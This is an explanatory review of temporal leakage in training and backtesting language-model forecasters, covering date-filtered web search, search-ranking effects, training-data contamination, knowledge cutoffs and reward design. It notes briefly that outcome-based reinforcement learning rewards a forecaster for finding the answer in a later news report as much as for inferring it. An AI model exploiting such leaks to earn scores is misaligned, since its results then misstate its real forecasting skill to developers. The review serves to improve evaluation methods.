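# Temporal information leakage when training and backtesting language-model forecasters

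## Why forecasters are trained and tested on past questions

A language-model forecaster is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that answers questions about future events with a probability. A typical question has a yes-or-no answer and a resolution rule, set in advance, that names the deadline and the source that will settle the question. Most recent forecasters are agents that search the web or an archive, open pages and revise their estimate several times before giving a final probability. Developers usually compare that probability with human forecasts or with the price on a prediction market such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability estimate.

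*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such attempt in full. The model had to estimate the probability that Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, using only information from before 11 June. Its estimate started at 15% and fell to 8% as it read about his first term. It then found an Al Jazeera article from April that mentioned ongoing nuclear negotiations, and raised its estimate to 75%. A closer reading of the article suggested that the talks ran through mediators, but the resolution rule required Trump to be there in person, so the model submitted 20%. The question resolved No.

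Afifi and colleagues use only resolved questions, whose outcomes were known before the model saw them, and have the model forecast as if the date were earlier. This kind of test is called a backtest.

The alternative is live evaluation, which means asking about events that are still open, recording the forecast and waiting. The outcome does not exist yet, so it cannot leak, which is why live results serve as a check on backtests. But live evaluation is slow. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, present FABench, a backtest of 287 questions to be answered as if the date were 1 July 2026. The questions' deadlines fall between about 2 and 184 days after that date, with a median of 62, so a live version would have taken two months to produce half of its scores. A live test that opened on 1 July would also have missed most of the models, including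 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both came out in September. Scores from live tests taken in different months are also hard to compare, because the questions differ. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast* that a resolved market supplies both the outcome and the price at the earlier date, which is itself a human forecast to measure against.

Training strengthens the case for past questions because it requires many known outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the attempts with higher rewards. A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a probability was right. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, gives the example of a die. The right probability for a six is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 100% receives a higher reward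 than the right answer. This luck averages out only over many questions. Afifi and colleagues used 2,113 training questions, with eight attempts at each. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, used 1,028 events but posed each at several earlier dates, which made 3,965 tasks. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained on more than 100,000 events in sequence.

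When a model trains on resolved questions, its reward is available immediately. Waiting for open questions to resolve could make training much slower. The training run in *Do Your Own Research* had 33 steps, each on 64 questions. If every step had to wait 62 days, the median time to resolution in FABench, the run would take more than five years by a rough estimate. Developers could pick questions that resolve sooner, and some do train on open questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, an environment in which the model researches open questions and receives its reward after they resolve.

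### Four dates

One FABench question asks, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for April to June will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for January to March. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published the April to June estimate of 0.4% on 13 August in *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026), so the answer is No. If a developer runs the backtest on 5 October 2026, four dates matter.

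| Date | In the example | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast date (t0) | 1 July 2026 | What the forecaster may use |
| Resolution date | 13 August 2026 | When the outcome became public |
| End of the model's training data | April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to their developers | What the model can know without searching |
| Day of the search | 5 October 2026 | What the live web contains |

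In a live forecast, the model searches on the forecast date and its training data ends earlier, so it can fairly use anything it can reach. In a backtest, the search takes place later, and the training data may also extend past the forecast date, so the developer has to exclude any information from after the forecast date.

A forecaster may use only information that was published by the forecast date. On 1 July the second quarter was over, but the ONS had not yet published the growth figure, so the forecaster could not use it. A bank's prediction published in June is allowed, even though it concerns a figure that was not yet available. Wang and colleagues apply this rule.

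By October, the answer is widely available online. A news report of 13 August, Avcıoğlu's *UK economy expands 0.4% in Q2 as services offset stagnant production* (2026), gives it in the headline. On 30 September the ONS revised the figure to 0.5% and left the first quarter at 0.6% (*GDP quarterly national accounts, UK*, 2026). A search in October can therefore return a figure that was not public even on the resolution date, though it happens to lead to the same answer.

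The training cutoff raises a different problem, because a search tool cannot remove what a model learned in training. The two models in the table have stated cutoffs before 1 July, but a later model trained on data up to the end of August could reproduce the 0.4% from its training data. Wang and colleagues therefore require the forecast date to come after the training cutoff of every model they test, and they accept that a set of questions goes out of date as newer models are released.

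### Scoring a forecast and rewarding it

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of Yes and y is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. Lower scores are better. The answer to the growth question was No, so a forecast of 20% scores 0.04, 70% scores 0.49, and 90% scores 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether the answer is Yes or No, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster with no useful information. A developer averages the score over all the questions in the test.

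The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: on average, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it actually holds. Say it believes the chance of Yes is q and reports p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared gap is smallest when p equals q. With a belief of 30%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 10% instead worsens the expected score by 0.04, and reporting zero worsens it by 0.09. Because every other report does worse than the honest one, the rule is *strictly* proper. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, lacks this property, since 30% and 1% earn the same credit when the answer is No. A proper rule does not guard against leakage, because a forecaster that has read the August headline will believe the probability is near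 zero and score almost perfectly by reporting that belief.

Developers reverse the score so that higher is better and a model can be trained to maximise it. Afifi and colleagues use 1 − (p − y)², so a forecast of 20% on an event that did not happen gets 0.96 and a forecast of 70% gets 0.51. This is an outcome reward, meaning that it is computed from what happened. They also give 0.55 to an attempt that ends without a forecast. Since a forecast of 50% always gets 0.75, a model that has found nothing still gets a higher reward by answering than by giving no forecast.

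Most of this work trains models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same question, and GRPO compares their rewards. Suppose four rollouts on the growth question end at 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. They receive rewards of 0.99, 0.96, 0.84 and 0.51, which average 0.825. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward. The rollouts that ended at 10% and 20% are 0.165 and 0.135 above average, so training makes the model more likely to produce text like theirs. The rollout at 40% is only 0.015 above average and has little effect, while the one at 70% is 0.315 below, so text like it becomes less likely. The adjustment applies to everything the model wrote in a rollout, including its search queries and reasoning. It doesn't depend on how the model reached its forecast, so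 training reinforces finding the outcome in a news report as much as inferring it.

The original form of GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards within the group. This is harmless on many tasks but does damage in forecasting, and Turtel and colleagues dropped it. The AlphaBet paper, by Ye and colleagues, explains the problem. The spread depends on which outcome occurred, so dividing by it gives Yes and No outcomes unequal weight, and reporting an honest probability is no longer the best strategy. If an event has a real chance of 10% and a model's rollouts already cluster tightly around 10%, their formula implies that training will pull the model towards roughly 1%. In their experiments, the division worsened the probabilities but barely changed accuracy, the share of correct top picks, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the harm.

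### What counts as leakage

Temporal leakage is any dependence of a forecast on information that was not public at the forecast date. A forecast depends on such information if it would have been different had the information never reached the forecaster. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) defines leakage from training data in the same way, comparing a model trained on text from between the forecast date and the end of its training data with an otherwise identical model trained without that text. News resulting from the same events is enough to cause leakage, even if the test question never appears in the training data.

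Leakage therefore need not involve the outcome. Training data that ends on 31 July 2026 could not include the August growth figure, but it would include a month of economic news that no forecaster had on 1 July, and that news could change the model's estimate. Zhang and Stadie count a question as exposed only if it resolved before the training data ended. That rule is sensible for a statistical method that needs to separate clean questions from suspect ones, but as a definition of leakage it would miss the July news.

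*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR in 2026) describes three ways later information can leak into a backtest. The first is retrieval, since a search limited to pages from before July can return a page that was updated later or has the wrong date. The second is the model's training data, which may extend past the end date the developer states. The third is the questions themselves, if someone chose and worded them after the outcome was known. For example, a question writer in October who knows that growth came in at 0.4% may choose 0.4% as the threshold, and a forecaster could use that choice as a clue to the outcome. FABench avoids this on the growth question with a fixed rule that takes the threshold from the last figure published before the forecast date.

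Paleka and colleagues wrote that these faults make published scores hard to trust, but that they had no proof that fixing the faults would lower the scores.

### A summary written after the deadline

The definition depends on the forecast date, and Levy's thesis contains a case where it is easy to pick the wrong date. Levy trained small models on the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest trading volume. Each model read a news summary written by a separate system with web access, then gave a probability. In this experiment, Levy used the market's current price as the target instead of the outcome, arguing that the price is a less noisy guide to the real probability.

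One of the markets was on whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The summary was dated 6 October 2025, almost three months after the deadline, and included a statement that the market would already have resolved to Yes. The model's forecast was 100%. Some readers took this as a clear case of temporal leakage.

In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy argues that it is not. The forecast date in this experiment is when the summary and the price were collected, and the model and the traders who set the price could both use anything public at that time. The market was still trading, at 0.006 (0.6%). The summary had misreported the events, and Levy had picked the example to show a model failing because of bad information.

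Levy is right under the definition above. The forecast date was 6 October, and nothing in the summary came from after that date. If the experiment had claimed to show what a model would have said on 1 July, the same summary would have been leakage, even though it was mistaken. The question is still odd, because once the deadline has passed, the task is to find out what happened. Levy calls the question "otherwise trivial" in the note. A good score on markets like this one would be free of leakage but would still be little evidence of foresight.

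The note does concede a smaller fault. Of the 1,024 summaries across two versions of the experiment, one contained the exact market price at the time of the forecast and seven contained a figure close to it. Levy counts these eight (0.8%) as genuine leakage. This differs from temporal leakage because the price was public at the forecast date. But the price was also the target, so the model could copy the answer in those eight cases.

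Levy also calculates an upper limit on the effect. Four of the eight cases are in the version used for the main results, and a model can lose at most 5 points on any question, so these cases can shift the average gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.039. The trained models led Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the comparison model, by 0.2 to 0.3, and Sonnet had read the same summaries. The limit is calculated over all 512 questions, but according to the note, the last 128 were the validation set. If all four cases were among those, the limit would be nearer 0.16, which is still below the lead but much closer to it.

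## How date-limited web search reveals outcomes

Developers who backtest a forecaster on the live web have usually relied on a date filter. Adding "before:2021-11-11" to a Google query limits the results to pages that Google dates before 11 November 2021, and DuckDuckGo offers a similar date range. Several early forecasters, including the Center for AI Safety's FiveThirtyNine (2024), depended on such filters or on the publication dates shown on pages. The filter is weak because it checks a date attached to the page, while the forecaster reads the page as it stands on the day of the search, which may be years later.

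El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited what these filters let through. One of their questions, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) before 2024. It opened on 11 November 2021, and the answer was Yes. Suppose a developer backtests this question in 2026, using the opening day as both the forecast date and the filter date.

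### From the query to the page

Search results can reveal an outcome even when the model's query, such as "North Korea ICBM launches", does not hint at it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system with web search, gives the example of a question on whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article reporting that it did.

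Google then has to work out which pages are old enough. Its guidance for website owners describes the date shown beside a result as its best estimate of when the page was "published or significantly updated". Google combines several factors to make this estimate because any one of them can be wrong. Website owners supply some of the evidence by printing a date on the page or by adding publication and modification dates in code that search engines read. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight About Time-Based Search Operators* reports that Google's public spokesman on search described the "before:" operator as still in beta. He warned that some sites give no dates and that others may not indicate when they have updated an older page. Google uses one estimated date for a page that may have had dozens of versions. If it uses the original date, and that date falls before the cutoff, the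 page passes the filter along with everything its owner has added since.

The filter occasionally fails altogether. In the summer of 2026, Google's date menu ignored the chosen range worldwide for several days, as Android Authority's *Google Search patches bug that broke time filters* (2026) reported. Typing the date operator into the query still worked, but a backtest that used the menu on those days had no date limit.

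The model next receives a list of results, each with a title and a short extract called a snippet. Google's *Control your snippets in search results* explains that Google creates snippets automatically from the page's content, so a snippet can include a sentence that the site added last week. The model can then learn an outcome without opening a page. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. The Nobel committee announced the prize in October, but one result dated 14 January 2024 highlighted it. *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, also lists snippets among the ways a date-limited Google search leaks later information.

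When the model opens a page, later information can reach it in several ways. One is that the page has been updated since the forecast date. For the missile question, the search returned a database of North Korean launches from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The database first appeared in 2017, but its editors kept adding launches through 2023. A careful forecaster in November 2021 would have wanted this database, since past launches are the natural starting point for an estimate. Wikipedia articles pose the same problem. FutureSearch points out that a model asked to forecast the New York mayoral election of November 2025 would naturally read the article on Zohran Mamdani and find out that he won.

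A search for the same missile question also returned a 2016 article on nuclear deterrence in East Asia. Its main text contained nothing from after the forecast date, but a snippet in a box of related articles beside it described an ICBM launch in December 2023. Paleka and colleagues note that comments and advertisements can also bring current material into an old page. Extracting only the main text would have removed the snippet, but not the launches in the database.

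Many developers check the filter by reading the date on the page itself, but this may not help. For example, one question, opened on 18 November 2021, was whether another state would join NATO before 2024. One of the search results had a last-updated date in 2020, but its text included Finland's accession in 2023 and facts from 2024. Judging by its address, the page tracked candidates in the 2020 US presidential election, so neither its subject nor its date would have looked suspicious.

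A page can also reveal an outcome without stating it. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, which opened on 7 October 2021, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could reasonably infer that none had happened. The page's address contains the date June 2025, which suggests that CNN published the whole page more than three years after the filter's cutoff date, rather than adding new text to an old page. Such omissions matter in forecasting because many questions ask about events that never happen. Newspapers rarely report that a war did not start, so a complete list of events may be the clearest evidence of it.

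El Lahib and colleagues describe these cases as recurring types but do not count how often each occurs. Their audit measures the total.

### How often the filters failed

The audit covered 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, with resolution dates from 2021 to 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries from the title and background. El Lahib and colleagues ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 different pages per question from each search engine. They fetched 38,879 pages through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

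They then had a model, gpt-oss-120b, score every page for leakage from 0 to 4. OpenAI released this model in 2025 with weights that anyone can download. The instructions illustrate the scale with a question on whether two countries will ratify a treaty by 2024, asked as of January 2021:

- A copyright notice from 2024 scores 0, because it is later information with no bearing on the question.
- News that the treaty's secretariat renamed a working group scores 1, since it concerns the treaty but does not help with the answer.
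- A report that one country joined a related initiative scores 2, as a weak hint.
- A ratification bill in that country's parliament scores 3, as a major signal.
- An official registry that settles the outcome for both countries scores 4, as a direct answer.

An omission can score at most 3, no matter how complete the list is, so the CNN timeline could count as a major signal but never as a direct answer. The audit therefore probably undercounts direct answers to questions that resolved No.

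The next table gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached each level.

| Highest leakage found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic or worse (1 to 4) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Weak hint or worse (2 to 4) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major signal or direct answer (3 to 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Direct answer (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These figures are shares of questions, and one page in a hundred is enough to put a question in the bottom row. Of the individual pages, 33.2% of Google's and 34.5% of DuckDuckGo's contained some later information, including trivia such as copyright notices. Fewer pages had useful leaks. On the 93 questions in the forecasting test described below, Google returned an average of 2.6 pages per question that gave the answer directly and another 2.2 with a major signal. A forecaster that opened ten of the hundred pages at random would see a direct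 answer on at most about a quarter of those questions. But forecasters do not choose pages at random, and a page that reports the outcome is likely to look relevant.

The percentages depend on how well the model scored the pages. Two people scored 134 pages by hand, at least 19 at each level, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's scores matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages, with levels 0 and 1 treated as one because neither helps a forecaster. Most mismatches were between neighbouring levels. The weighted kappa was 0.85, on a measure of agreement that counts large gaps more heavily than small ones and reaches 1 when two raters always agree. For pages that directly gave the answer, the model's F1 score was 0.82, which combines the share of flagged pages that really gave the answer with the share of all such pages that the model flagged.

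That is good agreement, but the share of questions with a direct answer is less certain than it looks. El Lahib and colleagues used the same 134 pages to check their instructions while refining them, so agreement on new pages could be lower. Small errors also add up, because a single page scored as a direct answer is enough to count the whole question as having one. If the model wrongly scored one harmless page in 200 as a direct answer, and such errors were independent, about 39% of questions with 100 pages would have at least one false alarm. A sample of 134 pages is too small to rule out an error rate that low. The true rate may be lower still, because the sample deliberately included difficult pages, and most harmless pages are probably much easier to score.

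The audit could also have missed leaks, because the model read only a selection of up to 30 passages from each long page, and the outcome could have been in a passage it did not receive. The broad finding is secure because the named cases confirm that the leaks are real and because leaks appear on both search engines, but the exact figures of 41% and 55% are less certain.

Older forecast dates had more leakage. Among Google's results, the share of pages containing later information was 46.3% for questions that opened in 2021, 46.5% for 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. The set had no questions from 2024. DuckDuckGo's figures followed the same pattern, within about three percentage points of Google's. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that older pages have had more time to collect updates. This is plausible, but the questions also differed from year to year, and the audit did not separate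 the two effects. Repeating the same searches a year later could have separated them. Using recent questions reduces the problem but does not remove it, since more than a quarter of Google's pages for 2025 contained information from after the forecast date.

*AIA Forecaster* reports a much lower rate. Based on a manual check of 502 search records, it estimates that about 1.65% of all search results contained information from after the forecast date. This rate is not directly comparable to the audit's because the search provider and the definition of a leak differ, and because it is a share of results rather than of questions. At 1.65% per result, a model that read 50 results on each question would still meet at least one leak on 56% of the questions if leaks were spread evenly. In practice leaks cluster on certain questions, which lowers that figure. The report also checked whether leakage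 had raised the system's scores on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and concluded that it had no material effect. A high share of questions with a leaking page therefore does not establish how much a score has risen. Measuring that requires comparing forecasts made with and without the leaks.

### What leaking pages did to the forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b's forecasts under five conditions that differed only in the pages the model received. They used yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data could not include the outcomes. They kept only the 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with a direct answer.

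| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints, major signals and direct answers | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Major signals and direct answers | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Direct answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

On these questions, all of the apparent benefit of searching came from pages that should not have been available. Leak-free pages barely changed the mean score, which stayed close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn. Pages with major signals and direct answers reduced it by more than half, to 0.108 (which the paper's abstract gives as 0.10).

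A median Brier score of 0.090 means that the stated probability on a typical question was 30 percentage points from the outcome, and a median of 0.014 means that it was about 12 points away. The means are much higher because a minority of forecasts were badly wrong, some of them even when the model had a page with the answer.

This last result is odd, since a model that relied on such a page would score close to zero. The task instructions may be partly responsible. They included a statement that the conditions for a Yes had "not yet been satisfied", a warning that search results might have ambiguous dates, and advice to put extra weight on the status quo. A model following them could reasonably discount a report that the event had already happened. Without these instructions, the leaks might have improved the score further. Because the scoring was imperfect, some pages may also not have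 contained the answer.

El Lahib and colleagues attribute the slightly worse result for direct answers alone to a lack of corroboration. They think the pages with major signals gave the model context that kept it from overreacting to a single misleading extract. The table only partly supports this, because adding the pages with weak hints, which also supply context, raised the score back to 0.128. With 93 questions and no margins of error, differences of 0.02 could be chance, but the fall from 0.242 to 0.108 is much harder to explain that way.

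All 93 questions were chosen for the test because a page had revealed the answer, so that fall does not show the usual effect of a date filter. On most questions in the wider audit, Google returned no such page. If the improvement of 0.134 applied to 41% of questions and the rest did not change, the average score would improve by about 0.055. This is only a rough estimate, because it ignores questions with major signals but no direct answer and assumes that a forecaster would find and use the leaking pages as readily as in the test. A real search would mix those pages with dozens of clean ones, which none of the five conditions did.

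El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge that the same model both scored the pages for leakage and made the forecasts. If it misread a page as reporting the outcome when scoring it, it might well make the same mistake when forecasting. Its forecasting score would then improve without any real leak if the misreading happened to favour the correct answer. This is more likely because the model had the correct answer while scoring the pages, and could more readily label an ambiguous passage a leak if it agreed with that answer. Using a different model as judge would address the shared misreadings, and hiding the outcome from the judge would address the bias towards the correct answer, though some leaks may then be harder to recognise.

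The leak-free condition removed whole pages, including any text that was already there on the forecast date. A regularly updated source like the missile database can be legitimate and useful then, but the leak-free set would exclude it if its editors had since added information on the question's topic. The score of 0.242 may therefore be worse than a forecaster without leaked information could have achieved at the time. If so, part of the gap between 0.242 and 0.108 comes from the loss of good evidence, and leakage inflated performance less than the table suggests.

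### Ranking leakage

In ranking leakage, every page is old and unaltered, but later events influence which pages the search engine places first.

Suppose, for the question on UK growth, that ten banks published second-quarter forecasts in June 2026, five above 0.6% and five below. A search on 1 July would have returned a mixture of both. In August the official figure came out at 0.4%, and journalists and readers took more interest in the forecasts that had been right. If their links and clicks moved those pages up the search rankings, an October search limited to June would list the low forecasts first. A model that opened the top three results would find three arguments for No and none for Yes. Its forecast would be better than one made in July, even though every page it read was written by the end of June and would pass a leak filter that checked for later information.

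Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, made this argument in 2024 in a response to FiveThirtyNine. He gave the example that if Israel attacked Iran, earlier articles that had predicted the attack would rise in the search results because they had been right, while many that had argued the opposite would become hard to find. A model that read the remaining results would then predict the attack correctly. Branwen stressed that this would happen even if every page were an unedited copy from before the event. He also suspected that Google had stopped listing many old articles. If so, a date-limited search would return fewer genuine old pages, and pages with wrong dates would make up a larger share of the results.

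Public accounts of Google's ranking make it plausible that later events affect date-limited results. Google's guide to its ranking systems lists PageRank, which uses links between pages to help decide which are likely to be most useful. An article that later proves important can gain links years after publication. Clicks also affect ranking. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* describes Navboost, which stores users' clicks on search results from the past 13 months. A search in May 2025 for pages from before 2020 could depend on clicks from April 2024 onwards, all later than the date in the filter. It is an inference that these signals also order date-limited results, but Paleka and colleagues point out that Google does not go back to its 2022 ranking system when someone asks for pages from 2022.

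Paleka and colleagues also looked for this leakage by running several date-limited searches. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about US politics near the top, even though the date became closely tied to politics only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The first result was misdated and contained later information. The second was an article on how the Electoral College works, which they regard as relevant to the query only because of the events of 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, even though the institute became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic and Wuhan is a very large city with much else to write about.

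The misdated result for "jan 6" is a demonstrated leak. The other results only suggest leakage, and Paleka and colleagues themselves separate clear cases from those in which they can only hypothesise it. The other results could have different explanations. Congress normally counts the electoral votes on 6 January after a presidential election, so an article on the Electoral College could match the query without any influence from later events. The virology institute had a public profile before the pandemic, though a smaller one. Settling the matter would require comparing the results with those Google gave for the same query in 2018 or 2019, but the evidence includes no such record.

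A search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East, even though the Hamas attack on Israel did not happen until 7 October 2023. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues searched for "June 18" with the same limit and found mostly neutral results about the date, with no mention of the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on 18 June 1815. If search engines simply favoured battles, Waterloo would have been an obvious result. The contrast supports their reading that later events affect what the search returns, but it rests on a single comparison date that they chose themselves.

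The most persuasive example may be a search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022. The top five results included a Barcelona fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, who later became a football star but was then a 14-year-old known only to the forum's readers. Yamal is also a gas-producing region of Russia and a pipeline to Europe that was often in the news that spring, after the invasion of Ukraine. A forum thread about the boy would probably not have ranked so high at the time.

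*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) raises the same concern about backtests of investment models. It attributes the leakage to search rankings based on clicks, links and importance assessed in hindsight, and repeats the example of the Capitol attack. This extends the argument to finance but is not independent evidence for it.

None of these searches measures how ranking leakage affects a forecast, but the audit by El Lahib and colleagues offers an indirect clue. Its leak-free pages came from a live search engine, so later events could have influenced which pages it returned, yet those pages did not improve the model's score. If ranking leakage had a strong effect, some improvement would be expected. However, the model received material from more than 70 of these pages per question, which would dilute any advantage that the ranking gave to the top few.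 A forecaster that opens only the first three results depends far more on their order.

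## When the model has already learned the outcome

Turning off web search does not make a backtest safe, because the model may have learned the outcome during training. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 120 resolved questions with no search tool or documents, and the model answered 69.2% correctly. Accuracy fell to 52.7% without the questions that had opened before the model's stated knowledge cutoff of August 2025.

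Those percentages fit 29 correct answers on the 55 remaining questions, which leaves 54 correct out of the 65 dropped questions, or 83%. The dropped questions may have been easier, but a comparison with GPT-4o suggests that this alone cannot explain the 83%. GPT-4o has a cutoff of October 2023, so it could not have learned the answers to most of the 120 questions in training, and it got only 53.4% right on nearly the same set. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o is a weaker model.

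### How later events get into a model

Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. If that text extends past the forecast date, it may include reports of the outcome. Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations and on data about which answers people preferred. This material is often newer. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) points out that the pretraining data for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, ended in September 2022, while the tuning data ended in July 2023. A developer who relied on the pretraining date could misdate the end of the model's training data by ten months.

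Researchers disagree about how much the later training stages matter. Paleka and colleagues warn that preference data can leak a small amount of later information, while Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, see no evidence that this stage extends what a model knows. Training a forecaster on resolved questions is different because it uses the outcomes themselves.

Even if its weights don't change, a model can also receive later facts through its system prompt, the standing instructions that providers often place before every conversation. According to Paleka and colleagues, the reported system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app included the fact that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. In a backtest run through the app, that prompt would have revealed who won the 2024 election. Developers who write their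 own system prompt can avoid this.

Even text written before the forecast date can leak later information if someone selected it after that date. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of financial news about companies that still exist. Small companies that did badly are more likely to have closed, so they are missing from the collection, and a model trained on it would be too optimistic about small companies.

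A model may learn an outcome as an exact fact or only as a general tilt. If it has memorised an election result, it can simply state it. A tilt is harder to detect. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe a model judging the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model whose training stopped in 2007 might call the article optimistic, but one that has also read about the 2008 crash may call it negative. The second model's answer mentions nothing from after 2007, so a check for references to later events would miss the leak.

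### Why a stated cutoff is not a guarantee

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable. Paleka and colleagues stress that developers don't design it to separate training data from test questions. It may cover only pretraining, and some developers, including Mistral, publish no cutoff. The dates researchers use can also vary. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another.

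Asking the model about an event is no better a test of whether it has learned the outcome. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was announced on 8 November, after the official cutoff.

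The model's first answer may therefore have reflected what it had learned to say about its cutoff rather than what it knew. But Paleka and colleagues add in a footnote that they cannot confirm a leak. The press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October, and the model could have guessed the most likely date.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o on far more facts. They asked it for economic figures and share prices on particular dates. They also showed it front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* with the dates removed and asked when they had appeared.

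| Task | Before October 2023 | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US economic growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Headlines placed in the right month and year | 90.4% | 20.7% |
| Headlines placed on the exact day | 47.0% | 7.9% |

The drop at the official cutoff is steep, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the model recalls nothing from after it. The economic figures are weak evidence for this, since they cover only 6 quarters of growth and 17 months of unemployment after the cutoff. The headline results cast some doubt on the conclusion, because random guessing among the days of those 17 months would give the exact date about 0.2% of the time, far below the model's 7.9%. The model could probably date some headlines because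 they mentioned a scheduled event, such as an election. Training data that ran slightly past October 2023 would also raise the rate, and a breakdown by month could help distinguish the two explanations.

GPT-4o's recall of data from before the cutoff was uneven. When it was given no other prices as a guide, its average error on month-end share prices was 0.37% for Meta and 36% for Apple, whose price series goes back much further. It also did better on large companies than on small ones. A backtest on prominent, recent events is therefore more exposed to leakage than one on obscure events, and most forecasting questions are about prominent events.

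### Tests that separate memory from skill

A correct answer about the past could come from memory or from good judgement. To tell the two apart, Sarkar and Vafa tested for things nobody could have predicted. They gave Llama 2 the opening remarks from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019, told it to consider only information up to the call, and asked for the company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19" did not exist at the time, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers.

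They also found that "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers about 2020, compared with 2.2% when they gave the model calls from 2018 and asked about 2019. When they added "supply chain" to the list, the shares were 26.6% and 19.7%. A forecaster could reasonably have warned about supply chains in 2019, so a single answer of that kind doesn't prove leakage, which is visible only in how often the warning appears.

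Their second test used 732 elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. Llama 2 received biographies of the two leading candidates and had to name the likelier winner. It picked the winner in 70% to 80% of very close races, which political scientists often treat as coin tosses. This result is less secure than the first because Sarkar and Vafa downloaded the biographies after the elections, so the biographies could have contained hints about who won. Such hints would also be leakage, but through the prompt rather than the model's weights.

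Tests published in 2026 show the same problem in models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 475 Metaculus questions. The 201 older questions had resolved before the earliest model cutoff, and the rest resolved after the latest. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, barely better than always answering 50%. In the first two weeks of each question, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer set, so the newer questions were not much harder for people.

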